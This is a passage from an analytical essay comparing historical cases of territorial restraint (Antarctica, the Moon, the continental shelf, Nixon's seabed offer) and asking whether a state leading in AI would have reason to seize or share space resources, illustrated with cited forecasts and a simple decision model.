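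Other governments reacted mainly by making claims of their own. Mexico did so a month later, and the State Department welcomed its declaration. *Subsoil of the Sea* (1950), by the American Branch of the International Law Association, reported that no state had objected to Truman's proclamation on the shelf. An international committee of the same association had collected official acts by Russia, Britain, the United States and a dozen others, some of which predated the proclamation. Both groups concluded that a coastal state's control of its shelf was already international law, although the American Branch admitted that this was partly a prediction.

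The lawyers also proposed that a coastal state control a 500-metre safety belt around each offshore installation, without treating the installation as an island. This is close to the idea of a safety zone on the Moon, except that at sea the coastal state would already have the right to the oil underneath.

Governments wrote rights over the continental shelf into a convention in 1958. Landlocked countries gained nothing from it, and according to a United Nations record, Austria later complained that the convention had "totally disregarded" their interests. Scharf (2013), in *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf*, calls the proclamation a radical departure from the older law, under which states controlled only a narrow strip of coastal water. The law changed with little resistance because most countries had a coast and could make the same claim.

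Some countries soon claimed more than the United States had. Argentina claimed the sea above its continental shelf in 1946, and Chile, Peru and Ecuador claimed rights over zones 200 miles wide. The United States objected to these claims because it thought international law did not require it to recognise them.

### Nixon's offer of 1970

The spread of such claims worried the American navy. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their ships and submarines to pass freely through narrow straits. According to the United Nations (1998), generally extending territorial waters from three miles to twelve would have put more than 100 international straits under the control of the countries beside them.

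The seabed was becoming more valuable at the same time. Offshore oil production had grown from less than a million tons in 1954 to nearly 400 million by the late 1960s, and companies were interested in the metals in potato-sized nodules about five kilometres down. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, called for an international regime over the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

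Nixon's *Statement About United States Oceans Policy* (1970), issued on 23 May, proposed a treaty in which states would renounce all national claims to seabed resources under more than 200 metres of water and treat them as the "common heritage of mankind". The plan divided the seabed into three parts.

- In water up to 200 metres deep, coastal states would keep their rights to the resources.
- From there to the outer edge of the continental margin, where the continent slopes down to the deep ocean floor, each coastal state would act as a trustee for the international community. It would issue the licences, collect international royalties and keep a share of them, and it could add taxes of its own.
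- Beyond the margin, an international body would issue the licences and collect the royalties.

Much of the royalty money would go to poorer countries. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president's decision to the agencies in the secret *National Security Decision Memorandum 62*. The royalties were to be high enough to attract signatures but low enough to encourage drilling.

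In the trusteeship zone, coastal states would have given up sovereign rights but kept much of the practical control. The United States could still have decided who drilled on the slope off its coast, but it would have owed part of the income to others and could not have used its licensing powers to stop foreign research. Nixon also refused to halt exploration during the negotiations. He asked governments to issue new permits subject to a future treaty that would protect investments made in the meantime.

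*United States Oceans Politics* (1973) points out that the United States would have gained more territory than any other country if every state had extended its territorial sea to 200 miles. The article attributes the offer to the weight of military interests in American policy at the time. After 1970 the balance shifted towards coastal economic interests, partly because of pressure from other countries and partly because American groups with those interests gained influence.

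The offer had supporters at home. In a July 1970 speech, *Seabed Convention*, the Democratic senator Muskie (1970) urged Nixon to ignore the critics and put a full proposal to the UN committee on the seabed. The administration put forward its plan in August. The General Assembly later declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, but did not adopt Nixon's 200-metre limit.

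Governments negotiated a much wider treaty, the Convention on the Law of the Sea, from 1973 to 1982. It gave each coastal state the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore. By the UN's estimate, this put about 87 per cent of known and expected offshore oil and gas under national control. An international authority received only the resources farther out.

President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of its rules on deep seabed mining, according to the White House's *President's Ocean Policy Statement* of 10 March 1983. But on the same day he proclaimed an American economic zone of 200 nautical miles, which brought new rights over minerals beyond the continental shelf, according to the White House's *United States Oceans Policy*. The United States had now claimed a large part of the deeper seabed, which it had offered to renounce thirteen years earlier.

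### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with Antarctica and the Moon. "Value" means the value officials expected at the time, and "verification" means how easily other governments could check what a state was doing there. The verification entries are rough judgements, except the one for Antarctica, where the Antarctic Treaty expressly lets its parties inspect one another's stations.

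| Case | Expected value | Upkeep | Rivals on the spot | Allies' claims | Option to claim | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Antarctica, to 1959 | Low or unknown | High | Soviet stations | Seven friendly claimants | Reserved, then frozen by treaty | Fairly easy |
| Soviet Union in Antarctica, to 1959 | Science and prestige; whales at sea | High, but paid without a claim | American and claimants' stations | None | Reserved, then frozen by treaty | Fairly easy |
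| Both powers on the Moon, 1967 | Unknown, apart from prestige | Very high | None yet | None | Renounced | Launches easy, work on the surface hard |
| Soviet Union in the Arctic, 1926 | Defence and shipping; resources unknown | Low at first | Occasional foreign expeditions | None | Used: islands claimed | Hard |
| United States on the shelf, 1945 | High: oil | Low | None | Neighbours had shelves of their own | Used: resources claimed | Easy near shore |
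| United States and the deeper seabed, 1970 | Rising but uncertain | Low near shore, unknown farther out | Few | Some states already claimed 200 miles | Offered to renounce, then claimed | Wells easy, military devices hard |

The two powers claimed areas next to their own coasts but held back from claiming areas far from home. Lakhtine wrote of a "region of attraction" around a northern country, and Truman called the shelf an extension of the land. The pattern also fits Argentina and Chile, whose Antarctic claims lie opposite their own shores, but it does not fit France or Norway.

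Nearness alone doesn't quite explain these claims, because it brings several advantages. A state can hold nearby territory cheaply, keep rivals out of it and use it for defence. States also have less need to argue over boundaries when each takes the area off its own coast. We have to use the seven explanations to work out which of these advantages mattered.

### Testing the explanations

The idea that states leave territory unclaimed because it has little value fits some of these cases better than others. The United States claimed the continental shelf when it expected oil there and made no claim to Antarctica when it expected none worth extracting. The Arctic decree fits less well, because Moscow claimed islands without knowing what was on them, though it did value them for defence. Nixon's offer fits worse still, because he was willing to renounce rights in an area whose value was rising,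 although he arranged to keep part of the income. Low value also fails to explain why leading powers declined to claim the Moon, since a state loses nothing by reserving its rights to worthless land.

The cost of holding territory better distinguishes what these powers claimed from what they did not. The continental shelf was cheap to hold, as the Arctic islands were at first, while Antarctica was expensive and the Moon much more so. But the Soviet Union paid for Antarctic stations without making a claim, and the United States kept paying for its own after signing the treaty, so a claim would have added little to what either was already spending. Cost mattered more to Eisenhower in 1956, because the navy was asking for work beyond what the scientists needed. It cannot explain Nixon's offer, since the United States could have controlled the continental slope off its own coast more cheaply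 than almost anyone else.

A wish to keep options open could explain both countries' Antarctic policy, but it doesn't explain the Moon or the 1970 offer, because in those cases a government gave up an option or proposed to. The claims show that waiting is a bad idea when it could lead to a permanent loss. A foreign well could drain an American oil pool, and a foreign expedition could occupy an Arctic island. Delay carried a similar risk in Antarctica until Article IV removed it.

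Fear of rivals and allies fits the American decision not to claim part of Antarctica, where the Soviets had stations and seven friendly countries had already made claims. It also fits the American claim to the continental shelf, where Washington found no rival and consulted its friends before acting. Yet in the Arctic, the prospect of foreigners arriving encouraged Moscow to claim. The Joint Chiefs used the same reasoning to argue for an Antarctic claim in 1958, and Dulles replied that a claim would not remove the Soviets. A rival therefore gives a country reason to claim territory if the claim can keep the rival out, and otherwise to negotiate. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew whether claiming the Moon would let it keep the other out.

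The explanation that fits the most cases is that the powers wanted a say over the whole area. It covers both powers in Antarctica, the treaty on the Moon and the American navy's interest in the 1970 offer. Even the two claims were limited in ways that preserved access. Truman left the water above the shelf open to all ships, and the Soviet government did not officially claim the Arctic Ocean. But the good fit is somewhat suspect, because every large power wants to exclude others near home and move freely elsewhere, which makes the explanation hard to prove wrong. It does make one fairly clear prediction, that a state will care less about access to the whole area when it can already use all of it without anyone's agreement.

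Norms and reputation did not prevent either claim. Lakhtine defended the Arctic decree with a theory about the expansionist character of imperialism, and Soviet writers later made the same charge against the claimants in Antarctica. Truman broke with a doctrine of free seas that was some three centuries old, and other governments copied him. Reputation better explains why neither power claimed the Moon, since both were courting newly independent states by then. But in 1983, when most of the old colonies had become independent, the United States claimed a zone of 200 nautical miles, which suggests that norms had not simply grown stronger after the 1950s. The claim did little harm to its reputation because the new convention gave every coastal state the same right.

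Indecision fits American policy in Antarctica up to 1957, but it only partly fits policy on the continental shelf, where officials took more than two years over the proclamation but still issued it. Ickes, whose department was going to run the shelf, pushed hard for the policy, and according to the United Nations history, American oil companies also pressed Truman to act. The Joint Chiefs supported an Antarctic claim, but no industry was waiting to start work there. Delay seems to prevent a claim only when no powerful group loses money from the delay.

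Verification limits what states can promise, though it was not one of the seven explanations. A government that gives up territory needs to know whether its rivals are keeping the same promise. Checking this was fairly easy in Antarctica and harder on the Moon, where inspection became one of the main disputes of 1966. Verification hardly mattered to the claims, because neither Moscow nor Washington was relying on anyone else's promise. It may therefore help explain why some agreements were possible, but it cannot explain why the powers wanted them.

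No single explanation covers all six cases. The best combination of explanations is that a state claims an area when it expects to find something useful there, can hold it cheaply and can keep others out, but prefers shared rules when a rival could deny it access. This also explains the changes in American seabed policy. The United States wanted narrow limits while it worried most about its navy, and accepted wide ones after the negotiations produced rules on free passage.

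### Accounts from political science

Two wider arguments might explain restraint without relying on conditions specific to Antarctica or the Moon. The first comes from the political scientist Richard Maass, whose book *The Picky Eagle* (2020) examines 23 opportunities for annexation between 1775 and 1898 to explain why the United States stopped annexing land as it grew stronger. Maass argues that American leaders worried that new states would bring new voters and might weaken the leaders' own party or region. Many leaders also did not want to give equal citizenship to people they regarded as alien, or to rule them indefinitely without it. After the war with Mexico in the 1840s, for example, the United States took Mexico's thinly populated north and left the populous south.

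Maass's evidence is strong for inhabited places, but neither of his reasons applies to Antarctica or the Moon, where there are no people to enfranchise. If anything, his argument implies that the United States would have been willing to take empty land, so something else must have restrained it. His account also covers only one democracy and ends in 1898, so it explains little about the Soviet Union, which annexed the Kuril Islands and part of East Prussia at the end of the Second World War.

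The other argument is that conquest became unacceptable after 1945. Mark Zacher, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), compared territorial wars since 1648. About four in five of those before 1945 ended with land changing hands, but only about three in ten of those afterwards. He traced the change partly to the fear that border disputes would lead to another great war, and partly to the falling benefits of conquest. The falling benefits make it hard to tell how much the norm itself reduced conquest, since governments with less to gain would have attempted it less often anyway.

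Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) used fuller data and found that the decline was narrower than Zacher thought. Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained fairly common. States adapted by taking small areas quickly and trying to avoid a war over them. They tended to choose places without civilians or a garrison, where the victim had less reason to fight.

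The norm that Zacher describes protects land that belongs to another state, so an American claim to Marie Byrd Land, which nobody owned, would not have violated it. Altman's findings give more reason to doubt that the norm covers empty places. They suggest that trying to seize land is easier where nobody lives, provided that the other side would rather lose the land than fight for it.

American pressure over Greenland has weakened the norm further. In January 2025 President Trump refused to rule out force to obtain the island from Denmark, an ally. In January 2026 he threatened European countries with tariffs over it, then ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat. A leading power was thus willing to threaten an ally to get its land, although resistance made it step back.

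### How far six cases can go

The six cases involve only two countries and are not independent of one another. Diplomats borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty when they wrote the Outer Space Treaty, and officials who negotiated over the seabed knew both. A government's decision to copy an earlier bargain is weaker evidence than the same decision reached independently. The choice of cases also matters, because someone who began with the Kuril Islands instead of the Arctic decree would think the Soviet Union much keener on territory.

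The causes are also hard to separate. The shelf was valuable, cheap to hold, close to home and free of rivals, and Antarctica was the opposite on each count. We would need a place that was valuable but expensive to hold, or near home but full of rivals, to learn which difference mattered most, and the table has no clear example of either. The Soviet motives are uncertain as well, because most of the evidence about the 1926 decree comes from lawyers who later defended it.

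Neither superpower has ever declined to claim something that was both valuable and easy to hold. The United States claimed the continental shelf, which was both, whereas Antarctica and the Moon were neither when the two powers made their decisions. Nixon's offer comes closest to an exception, since the seabed beyond 200 metres was gaining value and the United States could have controlled the nearer part of it. But he proposed that the United States keep control of licensing and some of the revenue there. The treaty he wanted also never came into force, so the country did not have to keep his promise once the resources became accessible.

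## What a leader in AI could take in space

Some researchers think advanced AI could make space resources both valuable and cheap to hold, which Antarctica and the Moon were not. A leader in AI, meaning a state or bloc whose AI puts it far ahead of all others in technology and output, might then be able to take exclusive control of most of the energy and matter in the solar system or beyond.

### From automated research to factories in space

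Building in space is expensive today because almost everything has to be launched from Earth, and people have to design, run and repair it. Automated researchers might design better equipment sooner than human engineers, and robots could work without air, food or a return trip.

The largest saving would come from self-replicating industry, in which machines mine local rock and turn it into more solar panels, robots and factories. The owner would launch only the first machines, which would build the rest. If a 100-tonne plant on the Moon doubled in mass every year, it would reach about 100,000 tonnes in ten years.

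| Step | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up some research | Established in part |
| AI does most research without people | Projected |
| Robots do most physical work | Projected |
| Factories in space build copies of themselves | Speculative |
| Solar collectors capture much of the Sun's output | Speculative, though known physics allows it |
| One country takes most of the solar system | Speculative |

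The evidence for the first step comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models are speeding up their AI research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. That research needs no mines or rockets. Robots are much further behind, succeeding in about 12 per cent of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's (2026) digest of Stanford University's AI Index.

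Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out in *Eternity in six hours* that NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory as early as 1980. Nobody has built one. The two researchers, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, think one could be built because living cells already copy themselves, and they assume that people can eventually do anything that nature does. But they expect this only "over the next few millennia", so their paper is weak support for a forecast about the coming decades.

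### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could dominate all others through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson calls his conclusions "lightly held".

His first argument is about growth on Earth. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same rate, neither gains on the other. Davidson thinks this would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. He models this with the equation

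Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose a leader starts with 60 per cent of world output, the other countries form a single bloc with 40 per cent, and the two sides neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the leader's economy has grown sixteenfold, the others' has not even tripled, and the leader's share has risen to 90 per cent.

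A country with less than half of world output could not do this, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about 25 per cent, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70 per cent.

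Davidson's second argument is about space. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, based on figures in *The Edges of Our Universe* by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021). Davidson thinks that harnessing all of the Sun's energy could raise output by a factor of a billion, provided that raw materials did not run short.

He uses a country with 90 per cent of world output to show how taking resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. If that country stayed on Earth, it would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if it took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, the others would have only a tenth of the energy even if they copied its machines. The leader would only have to take resources in proportion to its economy, and would not need any special advantage in space.

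For a country with 60 per cent of world output, the outcome would depend on how resources in space were divided. If every country took them in proportion to its economy, the leader would get 60 per cent of the solar system and its share of output would not change. It would stay ahead permanently but would not dominate, because the others would keep 40 per cent of a world economy that might be a billion times larger. If the first mover could take nearly everything, however, the leader might end up with more than 90 per cent of the resources, and its modest lead would become permanent dominance.

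Self-replicating industry could produce this second outcome, because a head start grows with every doubling. Davidson guesses that after AGI the stock of machines and factories could double in about a year. If space industry grew at that rate and the leader began three years before everyone else, its industry would be eight times larger, relative to the others', than if they had all started together. Its larger economy would multiply that lead by one and a half. The leader would then have twelve times as much industry as its rivals, and would hold about 92 per cent of the resources when these ran out.

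Davidson does not decide between the two outcomes. He expects the other countries to insist on their share if they see that the leader would otherwise become strong enough to dominate them. But he thinks the leader might reassure them by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty.

Davidson is most doubtful that a leader could stop other countries from copying its technology. Copying is easier than inventing, and a government would have to keep out spies and hackers and prevent foreigners from taking apart the chips and robots they bought. It would also have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects American AI to run factories in places like Germany, where the new self-replicating robots would be built. He thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated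 effort to keep its technology from spreading, perhaps by the United States and its allies against authoritarian countries, or by a small group that had seized power.

Davidson also points out that no country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. He adds that allies might hesitate to set a precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He also admits that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

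Davidson also deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a large omission, because a country that expected to fall behind permanently would have a strong motive to act early. He says outgrowing the world would not break international norms. That may be true of growth on Earth, but a country that took most of the solar system would have to explain how this fitted with the ban on appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty.

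### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilisation might capture the Sun's output and what it could do with the energy. They describe using the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, which is many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine rock, turn it into collectors and launch them into orbit. The new collectors would beam energy back to the mines.

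The two researchers assume that a third of the captured energy reaches Mercury in usable form, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, the machines would use up the planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The area of the collectors would have to double about 55 times, roughly once every seven months.

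With the swarm in place, its owner could send self-replicating probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI. They base this partly on the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and still builds a large structure. Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, so each would need fuel only to slow down on arrival. For comparison, they calculate the energy needed with 500-tonne replicators, the size of a cautious design from 1980. The times in the table assume that the launches use all the swarm's power.

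| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title of "Eternity in Six Hours" is the worst result for the small replicator. The fusion probes themselves would need only about an hour of the Sun's output, but the paper assumes that the collectors lose two-thirds of the energy and the launchers lose half of the rest.

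These times depend heavily on the size of the replicator, and nobody has built one that could survive in space. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They therefore assume 40 probes would be sent to each galaxy at that speed. If there were ten times as many large grains, probes would have difficulty getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes our own.

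If this is roughly right, whoever controlled the Sun's output could also be the first to reach most other galaxies. A rival limited to the sunlight that falls on the Earth would need more than a million years to collect the energy for the launch, which the Sun's full output could supply in six hours.

### The cost of waiting

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach, even for a probe travelling at the speed of light. Ord calculates that the region people could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. After allowing for the expansion of space, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. This reduces the region's volume by about one part in five billion, or some three galaxies, each year.

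A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range, and a delay of 100 million years about 2 per cent. Ord finds that these proportions hardly change for probes travelling at any speed from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light. The figures assume the standard model of cosmology, and he warns that the limits may not apply if the universe's expansion stops accelerating.

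Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that only the relative loss matters, and that it is too small to justify "a grand strategy of haste". A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster by one part in five billion, or raised the chance of surviving until the launch by the same amount. Waiting a century to decide what to do with the galaxies would lose about one part in 50 million of them.

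A leader without a rival would therefore lose almost nothing by waiting. If it had a rival, how much it lost would depend on how quickly the rival could catch up. If the first mover took nearly everything, the leader might lose most of the solar system and the galaxies beyond by waiting even a few years.

### The lead in 2026

No country is yet a leader in AI in this sense. Measurements from 2026 mostly put Chinese models between four and nine months behind American ones. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

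In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model, and found it about eight months behind the leading US models. The centre thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows the gap holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

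Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The two findings may be compatible, because a small difference in scores can represent several months of work.

Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Late in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Epoch's estimate that the gap between Chinese and American models was six to seven months. The article suggested the gap might grow to nine months, because American officials had restricted Chinese access to chips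 and American companies had made it harder to train new models on their models' output.

The next table extends the case of the country with 60 per cent of world output. It shows the share of space resources the country would take if its seven-month lead in AI became a seven-month head start in space industry and nobody interfered.

| Time for space industry to double | Seven-month head start | Three-year head start |
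|---|---|---|
| One year | 69% | 92% |
| Seven months | 75% | 98% |
| One month | 99.5% | Nearly all |

With today's lead in AI, the leader would get nearly everything only if its industry could double in about a month. Davidson would bet against growth that fast immediately after AGI. The leader's head start in space might also be shorter than its lead in AI, because a space industry would need factories as well as software, and China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Copying is already fast. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones.

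Today's space industry falls far short of what these scenarios require. The first square kilometre of panels on Mercury would supply about three gigawatts of usable power, 30,000 times the output of the 100-kilowatt lunar reactor that NASA ordered in 2025. NASA's plans for a Moon base do not depend on factories that copy themselves.

An economy growing this fast would not need space at first. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figures, and more than 10,000 times as much sunlight reaches the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, it would take about 14 years to match that sunlight, and other countries could use the time to copy the leader's technology. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would therefore have a reason to expand into space long before it needed the energy.

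## Whether a leader in AI would have reason to hold back

The United States and the Soviet Union declined to claim Antarctica and the Moon under conditions that advanced AI might reverse. But a leader in AI would still have rivals and allies on Earth, and researchers have suggested reasons for restraint that Eisenhower never had to consider.

### The historical reasons

Eisenhower doubted in 1956 that anyone could extract Antarctic minerals at a profit. A government that expected self-replicating industry to capture most of the Sun's output would have no such doubt about space. It might not need the energy at first, but its need would grow with every doubling of the economy, so low value might only delay a seizure of space resources.

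Holding a claim would also cost less. Eisenhower compared a claim to a horse that he would have to feed, but machines that copied and repaired themselves would need little upkeep. Keeping other countries away would be harder. The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, warns that the United States cannot project military force on the Moon. But it expects the first country with a lasting lunar base to have great influence over the rules there, and perhaps to block competitors from important areas.

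Forethought's *Our research* summarises a paper by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse on how a first mover in space might lock others out. In a soft lock-out, a country captures scarce assets, such as orbital bands or the best lunar sites, and denies them to rivals. In a hard lock-out, it uses force, for instance interceptors in orbit that destroy rockets at launch. They judge that there is about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that it enables a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. If these estimates are roughly right, a leader that took whatever it could would probably gain a lead but not a monopoly.

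A country with far better technology might need little effort to keep its rivals out of space by force, because it could stop them near the Earth instead of patrolling the whole solar system. But shooting down another country's rockets is an attack on that country. Dulles rejected an Antarctic claim in 1958 because only force could remove the Soviet stations. A leader in AI might find no foreign stations on the asteroids, but it would still have armed rivals on Earth, some of them with nuclear weapons. It could ignore them in space only if its advantage in AI were large enough to protect it from them.

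The leading powers lost little by waiting in Antarctica because stations on the ice did not multiply. In space, a rival's factories might double every year while the leader only reserved its rights. The leader would lose little by waiting if everyone else had to wait too, as under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, or if only distant galaxies were at stake, as Ord's figures show.

The United States hesitated over Antarctica partly because a claim would have offended its allies, and a leader in AI would need allies too. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. He expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own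 development. They could ask for a share of space in return for their machines and chips. They would have to make the deal early, because the leader would need them less once it could make everything itself. MacAskill suggests that democratic allies build more data centres and chip factories to strengthen their position.

A country that could go anywhere in the solar system without asking would have less reason to want a say over the whole area. But no country can do this yet, and until one can, each has reason to worry that another will shut it out. The motive is therefore strongest before the race is decided, as it was for the Moon in 1966.

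Norms would offer some protection, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans appropriation by use as well as by claim. But a party can leave the treaty on a year's notice. During that year, the leader's space industry would grow twofold if it doubled annually, but about 4,000-fold if it doubled monthly. Public opinion might also restrain a democratic leader. Davidson argues in his Forethought paper that cutting other democracies out of trade to dominate them, which would make everyone poorer, would conflict with many American values.

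Indecision delayed the American claim in Antarctica for two decades, but it would be less reliable at restraining the country in space. Under the 2015 law, American companies can already extract space resources without waiting for the US government to settle its policy on the solar system. MacAskill expects only a short time, perhaps a few years, between officials realising that widespread space settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

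### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much these changes might matter. All its numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them means anything.

A state can claim a prize worth 100 or merely reserve its rights. Claiming costs 1 a year until the prize arrives and secures all of it. Reserving costs 0.1 a year but keeps only half, because others will have taken the rest. The state discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, so it values 100 in two years' time at about 90.7 today. The value today of either choice is

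p × s × 100 / 1.05ᵀ − c × (1 − 1.05⁻ᵀ) / 0.05

where p is the chance that the prize exists, s is the share the state keeps, T is the number of years until the prize arrives, and c is the yearly cost.

| | Distant, doubtful prize | Near, certain prize |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the prize | 10% | 100% |
| Years until it arrives | 20 | 2 |
| Value today of the whole prize | 3.8 | 90.7 |
| Value today of the cost of claiming | 12.5 | 1.9 |
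| Claiming, after costs | −8.7 | +88.8 |
| Reserving, after costs | +0.6 | +45.2 |

The distant prize resembles Antarctica as Eisenhower saw it, and self-interest alone gives a government reason to hold back. Claiming loses money, while reserving costs so little that even a poor chance of half the prize makes it worthwhile. With the prize still twenty years away, claiming would beat reserving only if the chance of the prize rose above about 60 per cent.

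With the near prize, the state gains about 43.7 more by claiming than by reserving. Suppose that claiming might also cause a war, with a loss worth 1,000 in present value. The state is then better off holding back only if claiming raises the chance of war by more than about 4.4 percentage points. If the loss were ten times as large, that threshold would fall to about 0.4 points.

The result also depends on what the state gets in return for restraint. The next table changes one assumption at a time for the near prize, and in every case the state loses 0.1 a year by holding back.

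| Assumption | Claiming | Restraint | Added chance of war above which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint keeps half the prize | 88.8 | 45.2 | 4.4% |
| Everyone waits ten more years, then the leader takes it all | 88.8 | 54.8 | 3.4% |
| An agreement leaves the leader 80% | 88.8 | 72.4 | 1.6% |
| Half the prize serves 95% of the leader's aims | 88.8 | 86.0 | 0.3% |
| There is only a 5% chance of the prize | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.06% |

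The last row uses the 5 per cent estimate for a decisive advantage and assigns no value to a recoverable lead, which exaggerates the case for restraint. The ten-year wait looks like a large loss only because the state discounts the future. A state that valued later resources as highly as earlier ones would get 98.8 by waiting and 98 by claiming at once.

Restraint can be dangerous too, because a rival might use the time to seize the resources itself. If holding back carried a 2 per cent chance of a loss as bad as the war, claiming would have to add more than about 6.4 percentage points to the chance of war for restraint to be the better choice. Much of the disagreement about a leader's choice is over whether claiming or holding back is more dangerous.

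### Arguments for restraint

A leader might provoke an attack before it was strong enough to be safe. In his Forethought paper, Davidson expects that if a single company could outgrow the world, its government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, because industrial power can become military power. A rival state would have the same reasons to stop a leading country but could not do so through courts or regulators, so it might use force.

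The leader might reduce this danger by sharing. MacAskill argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Both options yield the same amount on average, so his argument depends on extra resources mattering less once a country has a great many. This is plausible for most things people want, since a population could become extremely rich on a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. MacAskill also notes that some people may not value owning distant star systems at all.

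Other aims have no point at which a country has enough. A government that wanted to create as many happy beings as possible might value the second half of the galaxies as much as the first. A government that cared about its rank might too, since a country with 80 per cent of the solar system could still worry about the country with 20. For a leader with such aims, the case for sharing would rest on the risk of war.

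Precedent is another reason for caution within a bloc, since some of its members could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Davidson gives four replies:

- The members might accept the risk, as people who stage a coup do.
- They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group among them could use to justify leaving the others behind.
- They might use AI to make a credible commitment never to split.
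- The leader might be one country, whose government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

Davidson finds the replies about ideology and a single country the most convincing. The appeal to ideology assumes that the allies would still agree after they had won, but they might not, since they would have most of a solar system to divide and no common opponent. Britain, Argentina and Chile were American allies who shared Washington's opposition to the Soviet Union, but they still quarrelled over the Antarctic Peninsula.

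Moral uncertainty gives even an unrivalled leader a reason to wait. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that almost every society has made serious moral errors, such as slavery. If people settle space while making their own moral errors, they could spread those errors across the universe with no way to undo them. The essay warns especially about digital minds, conscious beings that might run on computers in enormous numbers, under rules their creators got wrong.

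MacAskill's Forethought essay lists several unsettled questions: whether all people should get equal shares of space, whether future generations or digital people count, whether an owner may create beings that suffer terribly, and how many star systems people should leave as nature reserves. He has no good answers and thinks that letting whoever arrives first keep everything is very unlikely to produce the right ones.

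This is a good argument for a leader that admits it might be wrong, but powerful governments do not always admit that. Delay also helps only if the people who eventually decide are wiser than those in charge now. A leader that pauses to reflect while its rival keeps building may leave the decision to a government that has reflected less.

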